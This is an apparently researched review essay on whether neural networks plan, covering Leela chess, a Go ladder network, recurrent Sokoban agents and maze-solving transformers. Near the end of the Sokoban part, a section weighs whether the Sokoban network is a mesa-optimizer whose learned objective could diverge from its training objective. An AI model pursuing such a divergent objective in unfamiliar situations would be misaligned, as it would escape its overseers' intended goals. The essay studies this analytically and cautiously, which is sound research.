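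Lin and colleagues found a similar separation in BT4. For each of Leela's top two moves, they picked the 100 sparse components with the most influence on that move's probability. The overlap averaged 7.05% of the combined set, or about 13 of each 100 components, compared with 0.17% for random selection. Removing a component also affected later components for the same move more than those for the other move. Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. Some of the separation probably follows from the architecture, because the policy head computes each move's logit from that move's own squares.

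One of their examples is hard to reconcile with a full comparison of lines. White can give checkmate in one move with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture. Removing White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate, raises the queen move to 91.7%. A procedure that followed both moves and compared the results would choose the mate with or without the pawn. This failure shows that BT4 doesn't reliably compare outcomes even one move deep, though it may still do so in other positions.

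To fully compare lines of play, Leela would also have to consider different replies by the opponent and prefer one line because its final position is better. Cruz's puzzles can't show whether it considers different replies, since each line has one expected reply, and the experiments don't test whether it prefers a line for its final position. Poupart (2024) came closer to the question in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, which looked for features that distinguish pairs of game trajectories. But the analysis is mainly qualitative, and finding such features doesn't show that the network itself compares the trajectories.

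### Planning or sophisticated pattern matching?

Cruz concedes that the experiments can't determine whether Leela plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. The AAC rule, for example, could belong to a general procedure for following sacrifices, or it could be a learned pattern that happens to apply at several depths. Cruz suggests testing Leela on positions unlike its training data, or on chess with slightly different rules.

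The handmade positions give a small hint of what such a test might find. Cruz built them because the Lichess database seemed to contain no 112 puzzles in which both of Leela's top two first moves force mate on the player's next turn. Leela may never have encountered such a position in training. It didn't always choose one of the mates, even though some of the positions were relatively simple. In one position, Leela preferred rook moves, but L12H12 still attended mainly to the squares of the two mating lines, though weakly. When Cruz changed the position to discourage the rook moves, Leela switched to the mates and the attention became much stronger. The mechanism therefore seems to extend to unfamiliar positions to some degree, but not well enough to guarantee the right move.

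Lin and colleagues found the same link between future and present squares in the newer network. In a mate in two with the same key moves as the g6 puzzle, components representing the rook's attack were active at h4, and others carried this information back to g6. The network also represented that Black's pawn on h7 covers g6, which makes the opponent's reply possible. This is a single case, but it makes the original result less likely to be peculiar to one network.

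### How a Go network reads ladders

The Go network Leela Zero can take account of distant consequences without any sign of representing the moves in between. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) studied how it judges ladders. In a ladder, the attacker threatens to capture some stones, the defender extends them by one, and the attacker threatens again. The stones zigzag across the board until they reach the edge, where the attacker captures them all. The defender can escape if one of their stones, called a ladder breaker, already lies on this path.

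A beginner might trace a ladder's whole zigzag to see who wins, but Leela Zero's policy network can judge simple ladders in one pass, without any ladder information in its input. Du made 50 pairs of positions, each pair having one position with a ladder breaker and one without. The network's geometric mean probability of continuing the ladder was 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

Du then copied activations from the positions with a breaker into those without. Each of the network's 40 layers has 256 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board. Copying only channel 118 in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the full difference, while the next most important channel produced 15.7%. In Du's example, information needs at least four layers to travel from the breaker to the start of the ladder, and the network evaluates the ladder about as early as this allows.

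Channel 118 behaved almost identically when Du moved a stone so that there was no ladder at all. The channel therefore seems to detect a stone in a relevant place, and other parts of the network determine whether this matters. This looks more like a geometric shortcut than a move-by-move calculation of the ladder, although Du could explain only part of how the signal forms. The network also judged ladders much less accurately when they started out shorter or longer than the two lengths in the dataset, which suggests it hasn't learned a fully general method.

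The result is a reason for caution about the chess studies, because a network's decision can depend on something many moves ahead even if the network represents none of those moves. The chess evidence is stronger in this respect, since probes can identify the squares where later moves will land.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes how KataGo, another strong Go program, receives ladder information as part of its input. Finding this information in KataGo with a probe would therefore be weak evidence that the network had learned to compute it.

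### Other chess networks

In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues presented a transformer with 270 million parameters that, like Leela, plays strong chess without tree search. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) gives its rating as 2750. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes the transformer's method as a lookup one move deep, in which a program considers each legal move and uses the network's value for it. The first step of look-ahead therefore happens outside the network, and any further look-ahead would have to happen inside it.

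The same 2025 study reports that this network plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Tactics work almost the same way in Chess960, so the drop suggests that much of the network's strength depends on familiar positions. The drop doesn't rule out internal look-ahead, because the network could look ahead correctly but evaluate the resulting positions badly.

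Newer work has not yet answered the question for other architectures. *Chessformer* (2026) introduces a transformer design for chess and uses it in Maia-3, which imitates human players and predicts their moves with 57.1% accuracy. The paper calls its interpretability results preliminary and leaves the analysis of planning to future work. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that Maia-3 relies on later layers when its skill setting is higher, and compares this with the finding that human experts plan further ahead than weaker players. However, relying on later layers does not necessarily mean considering later moves. Probing for the 3rd and 5th moves at each skill setting would test more directly whether Maia-3 looks further ahead when it imitates stronger players.

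## Why does extra thinking time help a Sokoban network?

Extra time probably helps because the network uses it to improve a plan before making moves it can't undo. Leela's policy network does the same amount of computation for every move, so the chess experiments couldn't vary the time. The Sokoban networks in these studies have a memory that they can keep updating while the board stays the same, so researchers can make them wait before moving and test whether they play better. They do, but the improvement alone can't show that better plans are the reason.

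### Irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, the player moves around a walled grid and tries to push every box onto a target square. The standard training levels have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8×8 squares. The player moves up, down, left or right, and can push a box one square by moving into it if nothing is in the way, but can't pull boxes.

To push a box away from a wall, the player would have to stand between the box and the wall, where there is no room. A box against one wall can still slide along it, but a box in a corner can never move again. Unless the corner is a target, the level is lost, although the player can keep walking around until time runs out.

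Avoiding corners doesn't take much foresight, since a network could learn a simple rule against pushing boxes into them. Pushing the boxes in the right order is harder. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a level in which the agent first pushes box C one square to the right. Then, while trying to bring box A to its target, it blocks the way for box B, and the level becomes unsolvable. Neither push is an obvious mistake on its own. The agent could avoid the problem by moving A first, but to do so it has to take account of what box B will need later.

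### The network and its training

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the type of network that later studies examine, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). The most common version, DRC(3,3), has three memory layers and updates each of them three times per action. It chooses an action as follows:

1. An encoder turns the picture of the board into a grid with 32 numbers for each square. It uses convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights at every position.
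2. The first memory layer combines this grid with what it already holds. Each memory layer is itself a grid with 32 stored numbers per square, and it updates each number *c* by the rule *c*(new) = *f* · *c*(old) + *i* · *u*. Here *u* is a proposed new value, *f* sets how much of the old value to keep and *i* how much of the new one to add. The layer computes all three from the square and its eight neighbours.
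3. The second layer does the same with the first layer's output, and the third with the second's. This completes one tick.
4. The third layer's output goes back to the first layer, and the network runs two more ticks with the same weights.
5. An output head reads the third layer's final output for the whole board. It gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the future reward.

The network makes nine layer updates in sequence before each action, and its memory carries over to the next action. Each update uses information from only one square away, so information can travel about nine squares per action this way. A shortcut also gives every square the average and maximum of each of the 32 numbers over the whole board.

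DRCs are called "model-free" because Guez and colleagues gave the agent no simulator of the game and no search procedure, and did not train it to predict the next board. By contrast, Racanière, Weber and colleagues, in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent (I2A) that learns a model of its environment and uses the model's predictions to choose actions. "Model-free" describes only what the designers provided, so a DRC may still learn something like a model by itself.

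The agent learns only from rewards. In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, it gets 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, gets 10 for finishing the level and loses 0.1 per step. After an action *a*, training changes the network's weights in proportion to

(*G* − *v*) ∇ ln π(*a*),

where *G* is the total reward that followed, *v* the network's own estimate of it and π(*a*) the probability it gave the action. Actions that turn out better than expected become more likely. Later rewards count for less in *G*, by a factor of 0.97 per step, so the 10 points for finishing a level are worth only 1.6 if they are 60 steps away. This gives the agent some reason to be greedy and put a box on a target early.

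### The behavioural case for planning

Guez and colleagues first compared the DRC with other networks on ordinary ("unfiltered") Sokoban levels. After a billion training steps, the results on new levels were:

| Network | Built-in support for planning | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | None | 99% |
| ResNet (deep, no memory) | None | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 92% |
| I2A | Learned model of the environment | 84% |
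| LSTM (memory without a grid) | None | 74% |
| ATreeC | Layers arranged as a search tree | 57% |
| Value iteration network | Layers that mirror a planning algorithm | 56% |

I2A reached 90% in its original paper, under somewhat different training conditions, but that score would not change the top of the ranking. The networks with built-in planning did worse than three networks without it. The ResNet solved 96% of the levels without any memory of its earlier computation, so a high score alone is weak evidence of planning.

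Guez and colleagues took what they call a behaviourist approach, defining planning by its effects instead of its mechanism. They asked what a network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly would lack. On their account, a planner should generalise to new situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra time.

The DRC generalized well to levels with more boxes and from a small training set. After it was trained on levels with four boxes, its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven, compared with 18.5% for DRC(1,1), a smaller version with one layer and one tick. When both were trained on only 10,000 levels, the gap in success rate between familiar and new levels was 6.5% for the large version and 33.5% for the small one. Convolutions probably help, since anything the network learns about a box in one part of the board applies everywhere else. But the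 small version also uses convolutions, so the additional layers and ticks must matter too, though these results don't show how the network uses them.

In the third test, Guez and colleagues made the agent wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level by replacing its chosen actions with one that does nothing. During the wait, the network kept receiving the same picture and updating its memory. The agent's success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. An LSTM without a grid-shaped memory did not improve, so extra time doesn't help every network with a memory.

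### Which levels benefit from waiting

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3), with 1.29 million parameters, for about 2 billion steps. Without waiting, it solved 99.3% of unfiltered levels and 76.6% of medium ones. Waiting six steps, or 18 extra ticks, let it solve another 4.7% of levels. Beyond six steps, the benefit levelled off or fell slightly. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by the same group, reports the same 4.7% gain from repeating the first picture ten times.

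The choice of levels may increase the benefit of extra thinking time. Guez and colleagues built the medium set from levels that a DRC(1,1) failed to solve in ten attempts with its memory erased at every step. The set therefore favours levels that need more computation than one short pass provides. On unfiltered levels, the network has almost no room to improve.

Levels that the DRC solved only with more thinking time also tended to have longer optimal solutions. But this thinking time did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined. We would expect a correlation if the DRC searched in much the same way as A*. The DRC might explore positions in a different order, or it might not search in this sense at all.

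Waiting also makes the agent less greedy. In levels that Taufeeque and colleagues' network solves after waiting six steps but not without waiting, the agent brings its first box to a target about four steps earlier when it doesn't wait than when it does. The board is the same after the wait, so the change must come from the network's memory. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), the team's blog post on the work, adds that the agent places the fourth box sooner after waiting. This is weaker evidence, because without waiting the agent never gets all four boxes onto targets in these levels.

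The benefit of extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned better heuristics for the medium levels. If so, it solves some levels with quick rules and needs longer computation for others, much as Leela seems to look ahead mainly in difficult positions.

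### Pauses the agent makes by itself

Sometimes the agent walks in a loop and returns to where it started without moving a box. It loses 0.1 points for each step of this "pacing". Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that pacing gives the network time to compute, and tested this in several ways.

The agent made 13,702 loops on medium levels, counting overlapping loops as one. Most began in the first five steps, when the agent has the most to work out and a wrong push can still make the level unsolvable. Making the agent wait six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of these early loops.

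They then replaced individual loops by making the agent wait *N* steps just before it would have begun a loop of *N* steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then spent at least 30 steps following the same path as it would have after the loop. The median solution to an unfiltered training level is only 30 steps long. Waiting also removed most of the pacing. In 82.4% of cases the agent did not start another loop in the next *N* steps, compared with 98.8% after a real loop. Waiting is therefore a good but imperfect substitute for pacing.

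Pacing could also be a flaw that training had not yet removed. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that training was long enough to remove it, because the ResNet almost never walks in loops even though it plays worse. I don't find this comparison very convincing, because the ResNet has no memory. If it returns to the same position, it will compute the same thing again and can get stuck forever. Training therefore pushes the ResNet to avoid loops much more strongly than it pushes the DRC, which receives only a small penalty for them.

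The replacement experiment is better evidence that the time is useful, but it doesn't show that the network has learned to pace *in order to* get more time. The agent might wander until one plan is strong enough to determine its next move, in which case waiting would also remove the loops. This explanation fits the agent's behaviour on one of the team's handmade levels, where it had two equally good routes to a box, took three steps along one, then turned round and used the other. The team also trained a probe to detect from the network's activations whether the agent was in a loop. The probe reached an F1 score of only 0.31, against 0.13 for always predicting a loop, and the team concluded that the network does not represent this fact. A network could have learned to pace without representing it, but the result doesn't support the idea that the pacing is a deliberate strategy.

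### Better plans or better heuristics?

In an online discussion of *Pacing Outside the Box*, a reader asked how the team knew the network used the extra time for planning. It might instead extract more complex features from the board, as a deeper network without memory would. For example, a DRC might have a rule that a box is safe to push if a clear path connects it to a target. If the path is long and winding, information about its far end takes many ticks to arrive. Waiting would then make the rule more accurate and help most on levels with long solutions, which is where Taufeeque and colleagues found that it helped most.

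They offer two replies in their paper. The DRC's shortcut lets information cross the board quickly, so distance should matter less. The ResNet also plays worse, even though it covers a larger area in each pass. They call this weak evidence, which seems right, because the shortcut passes on only averages and maxima, which don't show where on the board something is, and the ResNet differs from the DRC in many other ways.

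Repeated computation can help solve a maze without any routes being evaluated or compared. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about earlier work at FAR AI, describes a network trained on 9×9 mazes and then applied to a much larger one. FAR AI is also the organisation behind the Sokoban study. In dead-end filling, every open square with only one open neighbour becomes a wall, unless it is the start or the goal. Repeating this shortens each dead end by one square at a time until only the path remains, so a larger maze needs more repetitions.

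Some of the DRC's failures also look unlike those of a search program. A program that keeps the best solution found so far shouldn't get worse with more time, but on one level from outside the training set the DRC succeeded with up to 16 steps of waiting and failed with 32 or more. On another level, it tried endlessly to put two boxes onto the same target. Neither failure rules out planning, since a network can plan badly and this one was never trained for such long waits, but they suggest that its method is less reliable than conventional search. On Guez and colleagues' hardest levels, a large DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% in ten hours.

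Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the behaviour strongly suggests search, but they can't rule out heuristics that take several steps to compute. Bush and colleagues raise the same doubt about the earlier results. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to look at how the network computes its moves.

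## How does the Sokoban network build its plan?

The Sokoban network grows pieces of route from the boxes and the targets at the same time, until the pieces join. Bush and colleagues had seen signs of this in the output of their probes, but a probe doesn't show which weights produce a route. In *Interpreting learned search* (2025, revised in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues looked for these weights and worked out part of the algorithm. They studied the same DRC(3,3) network that walks in loops and solves more levels when it has to wait.

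### The channels that hold the plan

Each of the three memory layers has 32 channels, for a total of 96. A channel is a grid with one number per square. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 by hand and found that many mark future moves. They call these path channels. A "box right" channel, for example, is strongly active on the squares from which a box will later move right. If "box right" is active on one square and "box down" on the next, the plan is to push the box right and then down.

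| Group | What the channels mark | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which a box will move in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Future moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action (local) | The agent's next move, on its own square | 4 |
| Next action (whole grid) | The same move, copied to every square | 4 |
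| Entities | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Unlabelled | Unclear | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels, which leaves 37 others.

A mark on a square shows the direction of a move but not its time, which causes a problem when two boxes have to pass through the same square in different directions. The network solves this with separate channels for moves in roughly the next 10 steps and for moves 10 to 50 steps away. A long-term channel holds the second box's move until the first box has passed, and the move then appears in a short-term channel. Together, these channels predict moves up to 50 steps ahead with an AUC above 95%. (The AUC is the chance that a channel is more active on a square where the move will happen than on one where it won't, so guessing would give 50%.)

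To test whether the plan is stored in the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the memory of one group of channels at a time. At every step, they replaced the group's activations with those the network computes from the previous picture alone, starting with an empty memory. The channels could still hold anything the network can work out in one step, but nothing it had built up earlier.

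On medium-difficulty levels, this reduced the solve rate by 57.6% for the 59 path channels and by 10.5% for the 37 non-path channels. The first group is larger, but doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times the loss for the non-path channels. The path channels therefore hold most of the information the network needs to carry between steps, though the others hold some of it too.

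The plan seems to persist mainly because the network keeps rewriting it. Each layer uses a stored grid to compute an output grid, which contains the path channels and feeds into the next tick. The "forget gate" sets how much of the stored grid to keep. When Taufeeque and colleagues fixed this gate at its average value, the solve rate fell by only 2.66%. Fixing the stored grid at its average at the start of each step reduced the solve rate by 21.28%, and when they did the same to the output grid, the network solved no levels.

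### How a route grows

The network extends its plan through its convolution kernels, which are 3×3 blocks of weights that connect one channel to another. A kernel can pass a mark only to neighbouring squares, so a long route takes many updates to build.

The kernels that process the picture create the first segments. They activate "box right" on squares to the right of a box, "box down" on squares below it, and so on. Near a target they do the reverse, activating "box right" on squares to its left, since a box there would have to move right to reach the target.

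Other kernels then extend these segments in both directions. In a simplified form that leaves out the gates, the "box right" value *r* on square *x* of a row changes as follows:

*r*(*x*) ← *a* · *r*(*x*−1) + *b* · *r*(*x*+1) + *s*(*x*).

The first term extends the plan forward, because a box that moves right from square *x*−1 reaches *x* and will probably continue. The second extends it backward, because a box that is to move right from *x*+1 probably came from *x*. The last term, *s*(*x*), is the input from the board, which is positive near boxes and targets and negative at obstacles.

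Separate kernels handle turns, for example by connecting "box right" to "box down". Their weights are smaller than those of the kernels that extend a route straight ahead, so a route normally continues in a straight line and turns when it can go no further. Taufeeque and colleagues call the extension kernels a transition model because they encode where a push takes a box.

Take an idealised corridor with a box on square 1 and a target on square 7. To get there, the box has to move right from each of the squares 1 to 6. Suppose that the network starts with a mark at each end of this route and adds one square per tick at each end:

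| Tick | Squares marked "box right" | Squares marked if the plan grows only from the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1 to 6 (complete) | 1 to 3 |
| 5 | 1 to 6 | 1 to 6 (complete) |

The two ends meet after two ticks, while extending the plan from the box alone takes five. The real network's timing differs because it can extend a plan in each of its three layers, and the first segments may cover several squares. On a 20×20 level, the plan reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps, or twelve ticks.

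### Pruning and competition

If there is a wall on square 4, the segment from the box can grow only to square 3 and the segment from the target only to square 5, because the wall adds a negative value that cancels any further extension. Targets and boxes produce similar stopping signals. Without these signals, the kernels would continue the route past the target.

The same kernels then remove the two useless segments. They pass on negative values as well as positive ones, so the backward kernel carries the wall's negative value from square 4 to square 3, and the forward kernel carries it to square 5. If it is strong enough to turn one more square negative on each side per tick, this is what happens:

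- At tick 3, squares 3 and 5 turn negative.
- At tick 4, squares 2 and 6 turn negative.
- At tick 5, the box's own square turns negative, and the plan to push it right is gone.

In the real network, positive and negative values spread at the same time, and the strength of a route depends on the balance between them. Taufeeque and colleagues tested the pruning by making negative values positive and checking whether the neighbouring square of the plan then kept its activation. It did in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels but only 48.9% for the short-term ones. They suggest that negative values in the short-term channels have other uses, such as preventing moves that would make the level unsolvable.

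One of these uses is to choose between directions. If the box in the corridor could also go down from square 1, both "box right" and "box down" might be active there. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square, so the strongest one gradually suppresses the rest. The long-term channels are not part of this competition, so the network can keep a plan for later even if it conflicts with the next move.

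A handmade level shows this competition. A box can reach its target by two equally good routes, down and then right or right and then down. Both routes appear in the network's memory at first, but within the next two steps the one that starts with "down" wins because the "down" channels reinforce themselves slightly more. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active, which shows that these weights are responsible for the choice, at least on this level.

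The network then turns the box's route into moves for the agent. Because the agent has to stand behind the box to push it, the network copies the route into the agent-movement channels with a shift of one square. In the corridor, the agent would move right from squares 0 to 5. Similar extension kernels then connect the agent's current position to the square where it has to start pushing. The next-action channels pick out the first move of this path and spread it over the whole grid, where the output head reads it.

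### Editing a channel or editing through a probe

If the labels are right, changing a path channel should change what the agent does. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on 10,000 transitions by altering the activations to favour a different move and counting how often the agent made it. They compared the results with scores from their 2024 paper, in which they had made similar edits using probe weights.

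| What the edit changes | Success using channels | Success using a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |

Editing both kinds of movement channel together succeeded in 88.1% of cases. Editing the next-action channels succeeded in about 99%, which is unsurprising because these channels come just before the output.

Taufeeque and colleagues report that editing by channel label works better than editing through the probes, but don't explain why. One possible reason is that a probe is trained only to predict the plan, so it also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Suppose that one channel determines the agent's path and another contains a copy that the network uses for something else. The probe may use both to predict the plan accurately, but an edit based on its weights would then put part of the change in the copy,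 where it has no effect on the next move.

This would fit the results for agent movement, where the gap is large. For box movement, the gap of 3.8 percentage points is too small to show much, because the error margins overlap. The test conditions also differed, with the probes tested on hard levels and the channels apparently on medium ones. In addition, the probe scores are best-case figures, which count a success if any of the three other directions worked without getting a box stuck in an obvious way. Averaged over all attempted directions, the probes succeeded in only 49.3% of cases for boxes and 7.1% for the agent.

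The agent-movement channels scored low because they matter only when the agent is walking without pushing a box, and the test also included moves in which it pushed one.

In this network, single channels are good units to study. The 2024 paper reports that individual channels predicted the agent's next action about as well as probes trained on all of a layer's channels. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express the activations as a larger set of components with only a few active at a time, scored an average of 5.9 F1 points lower than the channels.

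### Larger levels and other training runs

The way the extension kernels work also helps explain why the network fails on large levels. The kernels can process a board of any size, but the output head can't, so the team replaced it with a small readout of 135 parameters. The modified network solved a level with a long detour at 20×20 squares but failed on the 30×30 and 40×40 versions. The plan faded as it grew and couldn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares.

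If fading is the problem, stronger kernels should help. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied all the kernels that update the output grid by 1.2, and the network solved the 40×40 level. It also solved zigzag levels up to 25×25, compared with 15×15 before. But with a factor of 1.4 on the 40×40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere changed chaotically.

A toy calculation shows why the range of useful factors might be so narrow. If a mark keeps 80% of its strength each time it moves to the next square, only 0.8¹⁵, or about 4%, is left after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the 80% to 96%, which leaves about 54% after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.4 gives 112%, so the mark grows stronger at every square until something else limits it, and a wrong path may become too strong for negative values to remove.

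The experiment supports the claim that plans fail on large levels because they fade. It is weaker evidence for the exact role of the path channels, because scaling only their kernels worked less well than scaling all the kernels that update the output grid.

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from different random starting points. They labelled the channels in these networks automatically, using an AUC above 0.95 as the main criterion. On the original network, this method matched the manual labels for box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7%. In each new network, they found between 28 and 36 box- and agent-movement channels, including short-term and long-term ones. All four networks had similar extension kernels, and most showed the competition between directions. So the algorithm isn't specific to one training run, though the same design trained on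 the same game might be expected to reach similar solutions.

The competition appears early in training. In the original network, the weights between directions changed from mutual support to mutual inhibition at about 10 to 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through. This fits the earlier finding that waiting became useful within the first 70 million steps, but the timing alone doesn't show that one caused the other.

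The clear forward and backward patterns in these kernels come from averaging over many of them. Most of the individual kernels that connect the "box down" channels to each other don't show the ideal pattern, so the simple description leaves out a lot of what individual weights do. The network as a whole may still behave like the average, since it adds up the contributions of all these kernels.

### Is this search?

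In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They defined search as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They saw the network replace one plan with another, but found no sign that it held several plans at once or had a way to choose between them.

They had also used probes for the network's estimate of future reward to look for the values of individual plans. A probe with access to the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variation in this estimate. But averaging the activations over the board worked almost as well, so the probe was probably just counting the squares on the agent's path. Probes for single squares were less accurate, and the team couldn't find the values of different plans in those probes' output.

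The later work fills part of this gap. On the handmade level, the network holds two routes in memory at once, and a known set of weights selects one. This meets the definition of search as look-ahead that generates and compares more than one line, at least for a single box's route. The network compares directions on one square, but the values on that square depend on what happens further along each route, because the extension kernels carry positive and negative values back to it.

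Taufeeque and colleagues therefore compare the strength of the path channels to a search program's value function. However, the strength reflects how close a route is to completion more than how good it is. They showed this by starting the network with two partly built routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each needed two more squares to reach the target, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it chose the shorter one.

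Routes normally grow from scratch at a similar speed, so the first to connect is usually also the shortest. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, finds short paths in the same way, by exploring outward one step at a time and stopping when it reaches the goal. A method can count as search without calculating the length of every complete route. The dead-end-filling network in *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* also uses local updates, but it never chooses between routes.

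There is much less evidence that the DRC searches over whole solutions to a level. A conventional program would work out what the board looks like after each push and continue from there. The DRC has no single representation of such a future board and plans for each box separately, which is a serious limitation in levels like the one where pushing box A blocks the way for box B. The long-term channels let the network store overlapping routes, but Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how it decides when to switch between boxes.

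The network probably searches for routes, but how it combines them is mostly unknown. Searching for routes would also explain why the thinking time it needs doesn't correlate with the number of positions that A* examines. A* works through arrangements of the whole board, whereas the DRC extends many pieces of route in parallel.

### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues also claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a learned system that itself pursues an objective. The concern is that this objective could differ from the one used in training, so a system might do well in training and then pursue something else.

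In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues present the DRC as a real example of such a system, citing its planning process and learned value function. They also find that the two objectives differ. Training penalises each step by 0.1 points, but the values in the path channels ignore route length. Choosing the 13-square route over the 7-square one would lose at least 0.6 points in extra steps. They call this difference benign because it rarely matters when routes grow from scratch.

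The DRC can be said to pursue an objective in the limited sense that it builds routes to particular targets, drops those that fail and acts on the one it selects, rather than only reacting to the board in fixed ways. Editing the route changes the agent's behaviour in the expected direction.

A stricter definition would require the network to represent its objective separately from the plan, so that the same planner could use a different objective. The paper gives no evidence of this separation. The path channels contain both the plan and its value, and the preference for short routes comes from the speed at which the kernels extend them. The target squares are a kind of represented goal, but they come directly from the input image. It is unclear whether such a network has an objective of its own or only a built-in method for connecting boxes to targets.

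The team is more cautious in its own posts about what the label implies. In the 2024 post on pacing, Taufeeque and colleagues already called the DRC a mesa-optimizer, but added that it might not behave as a utility maximizer, a system that consistently chooses whatever scores highest on some measure. The post on dead-end filling calls its maze network "technically a learned optimizer" because the network can connect any two points in a maze, but adds that its range of possible goals is too narrow to reveal much about more capable systems. The same objection applies less strongly to the DRC, since Sokoban requires longer plans and has several goals at once.

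Calling the DRC a mesa-optimizer therefore seems defensible in a broad sense. But the evidence doesn't show that it would pursue its objective in unfamiliar circumstances, the behaviour that makes mesa-optimizers a safety concern. The value function also differs from the training reward in only one known way, and researchers had to place half-built routes in the network's memory to reveal that difference.

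### What remains unexplained

The 21 unlabelled channels are the most obvious gap. The paper calls them not very useful in one place, but elsewhere says they are sometimes important and apparently involved in harder levels. Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that these channels affect the agent's actions only through the short-term path channels, which predict the next move with an AUC above 99%. They call the unlabelled channels heuristics but don't know what most of them compute.

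The line between labelled and unlabelled channels is also less clear than the table of groups suggests. Taufeeque and colleagues fitted a linear model to predict each channel's activations from the current board and the future moves, then compared it with a model that used only the board. Adding the future moves raised the average correlation with the real activations as follows:

| Group | Board only | Board and future moves |
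|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 21% | 66% |
| Agent movement | 13% | 51% |
| Combined path | 23% | 48% |
| Unlabelled | 16% | 40% |

By this measure, the unlabelled channels contain about as much additional information about future moves as the combined path channels, which make up nearly half of the 59. The measure is crude because a linear model misses information such as alternative routes that the network later rejects. Still, some of the unlabelled channels may well be part of the plan.

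Several behaviours also remain unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves steps. The network tends to extend routes towards boxes and targets rather than in every direction, but only when the two are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. A tiny change, such as moving the agent by one square, can make the network choose a different plan.

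All five networks have the same architecture, and their convolutions make it natural to build a route one square at a time. A transformer, which can move information between distant squares in one layer, might learn a very different method for the same game.

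## Do maze-solving networks represent a route, or only the maze and the goal?

Most of the maze-solving networks that researchers have examined represent the maze or the goal, and only a few clearly represent a route. This makes an agent's behavior harder to predict, because an observer who can read only a map and a goal from a network has to work out the route and then assume that the agent will take it.

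### A maze with nine squares

The lines in this small maze connect squares that have no wall between them:

```
A---B---C
|
D   E---F
|       |
G---H---I
```

The agent starts at G and the goal is C. The map is the list of eight connections, and the route is G, D, A, B, C. If one probe recovers all eight connections and another recovers the goal, neither gives the first move. The agent can go up or right from G, and C is both above G and to its right. Going right leads to F, just below the goal, but a wall separates F from C. To find that "up" is correct, someone has to follow the connections, for example backwards from C to B, A, D and G.

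If we now put a wall between A and B and remove the one between F and C, seven of the eight connections stay the same and the goal doesn't move, but the route becomes G, H, I, F, C. Every square between the start and the goal is different. A map probe's output should barely change and a goal probe's shouldn't change at all, while a route probe's output should change for every move.

An observer who knows the maze and the goal could compute the shortest route with a few lines of code. But that route predicts the agent's moves only if the agent is heading for that goal and finds the shortest way there. Several of the networks below often fail to do one or the other.

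### Maps in transformers that read mazes as text

The best evidence for maps comes from transformers that receive a maze as text. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) listed each maze's pairs of connected squares in random order, followed by the start and the target. The transformer then had to write the path one square at a time. Their best network, with about 9.6 million parameters, gave exactly the right path in 82.4% of 6×6 mazes. Its path reached the target in 99.2% of mazes but stayed within the walls in only 84.0%, so it sometimes reached the target by passing through a wall.

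The team looked for a map of the maze in a single vector, the one at the last token (word or symbol) before the network starts to write the path. They trained a separate linear probe for each square and each of the four directions to predict whether there is a wall. The probes were most accurate at layer 2 and became less accurate in later layers. Layer 2 was also usually the best layer in the networks where the probes exceeded 90% accuracy. These accuracies are slightly inflated because the outer walls are always there. In a 6×6 maze, 24 of the 144 probes can get every answer right without using any information from the network.

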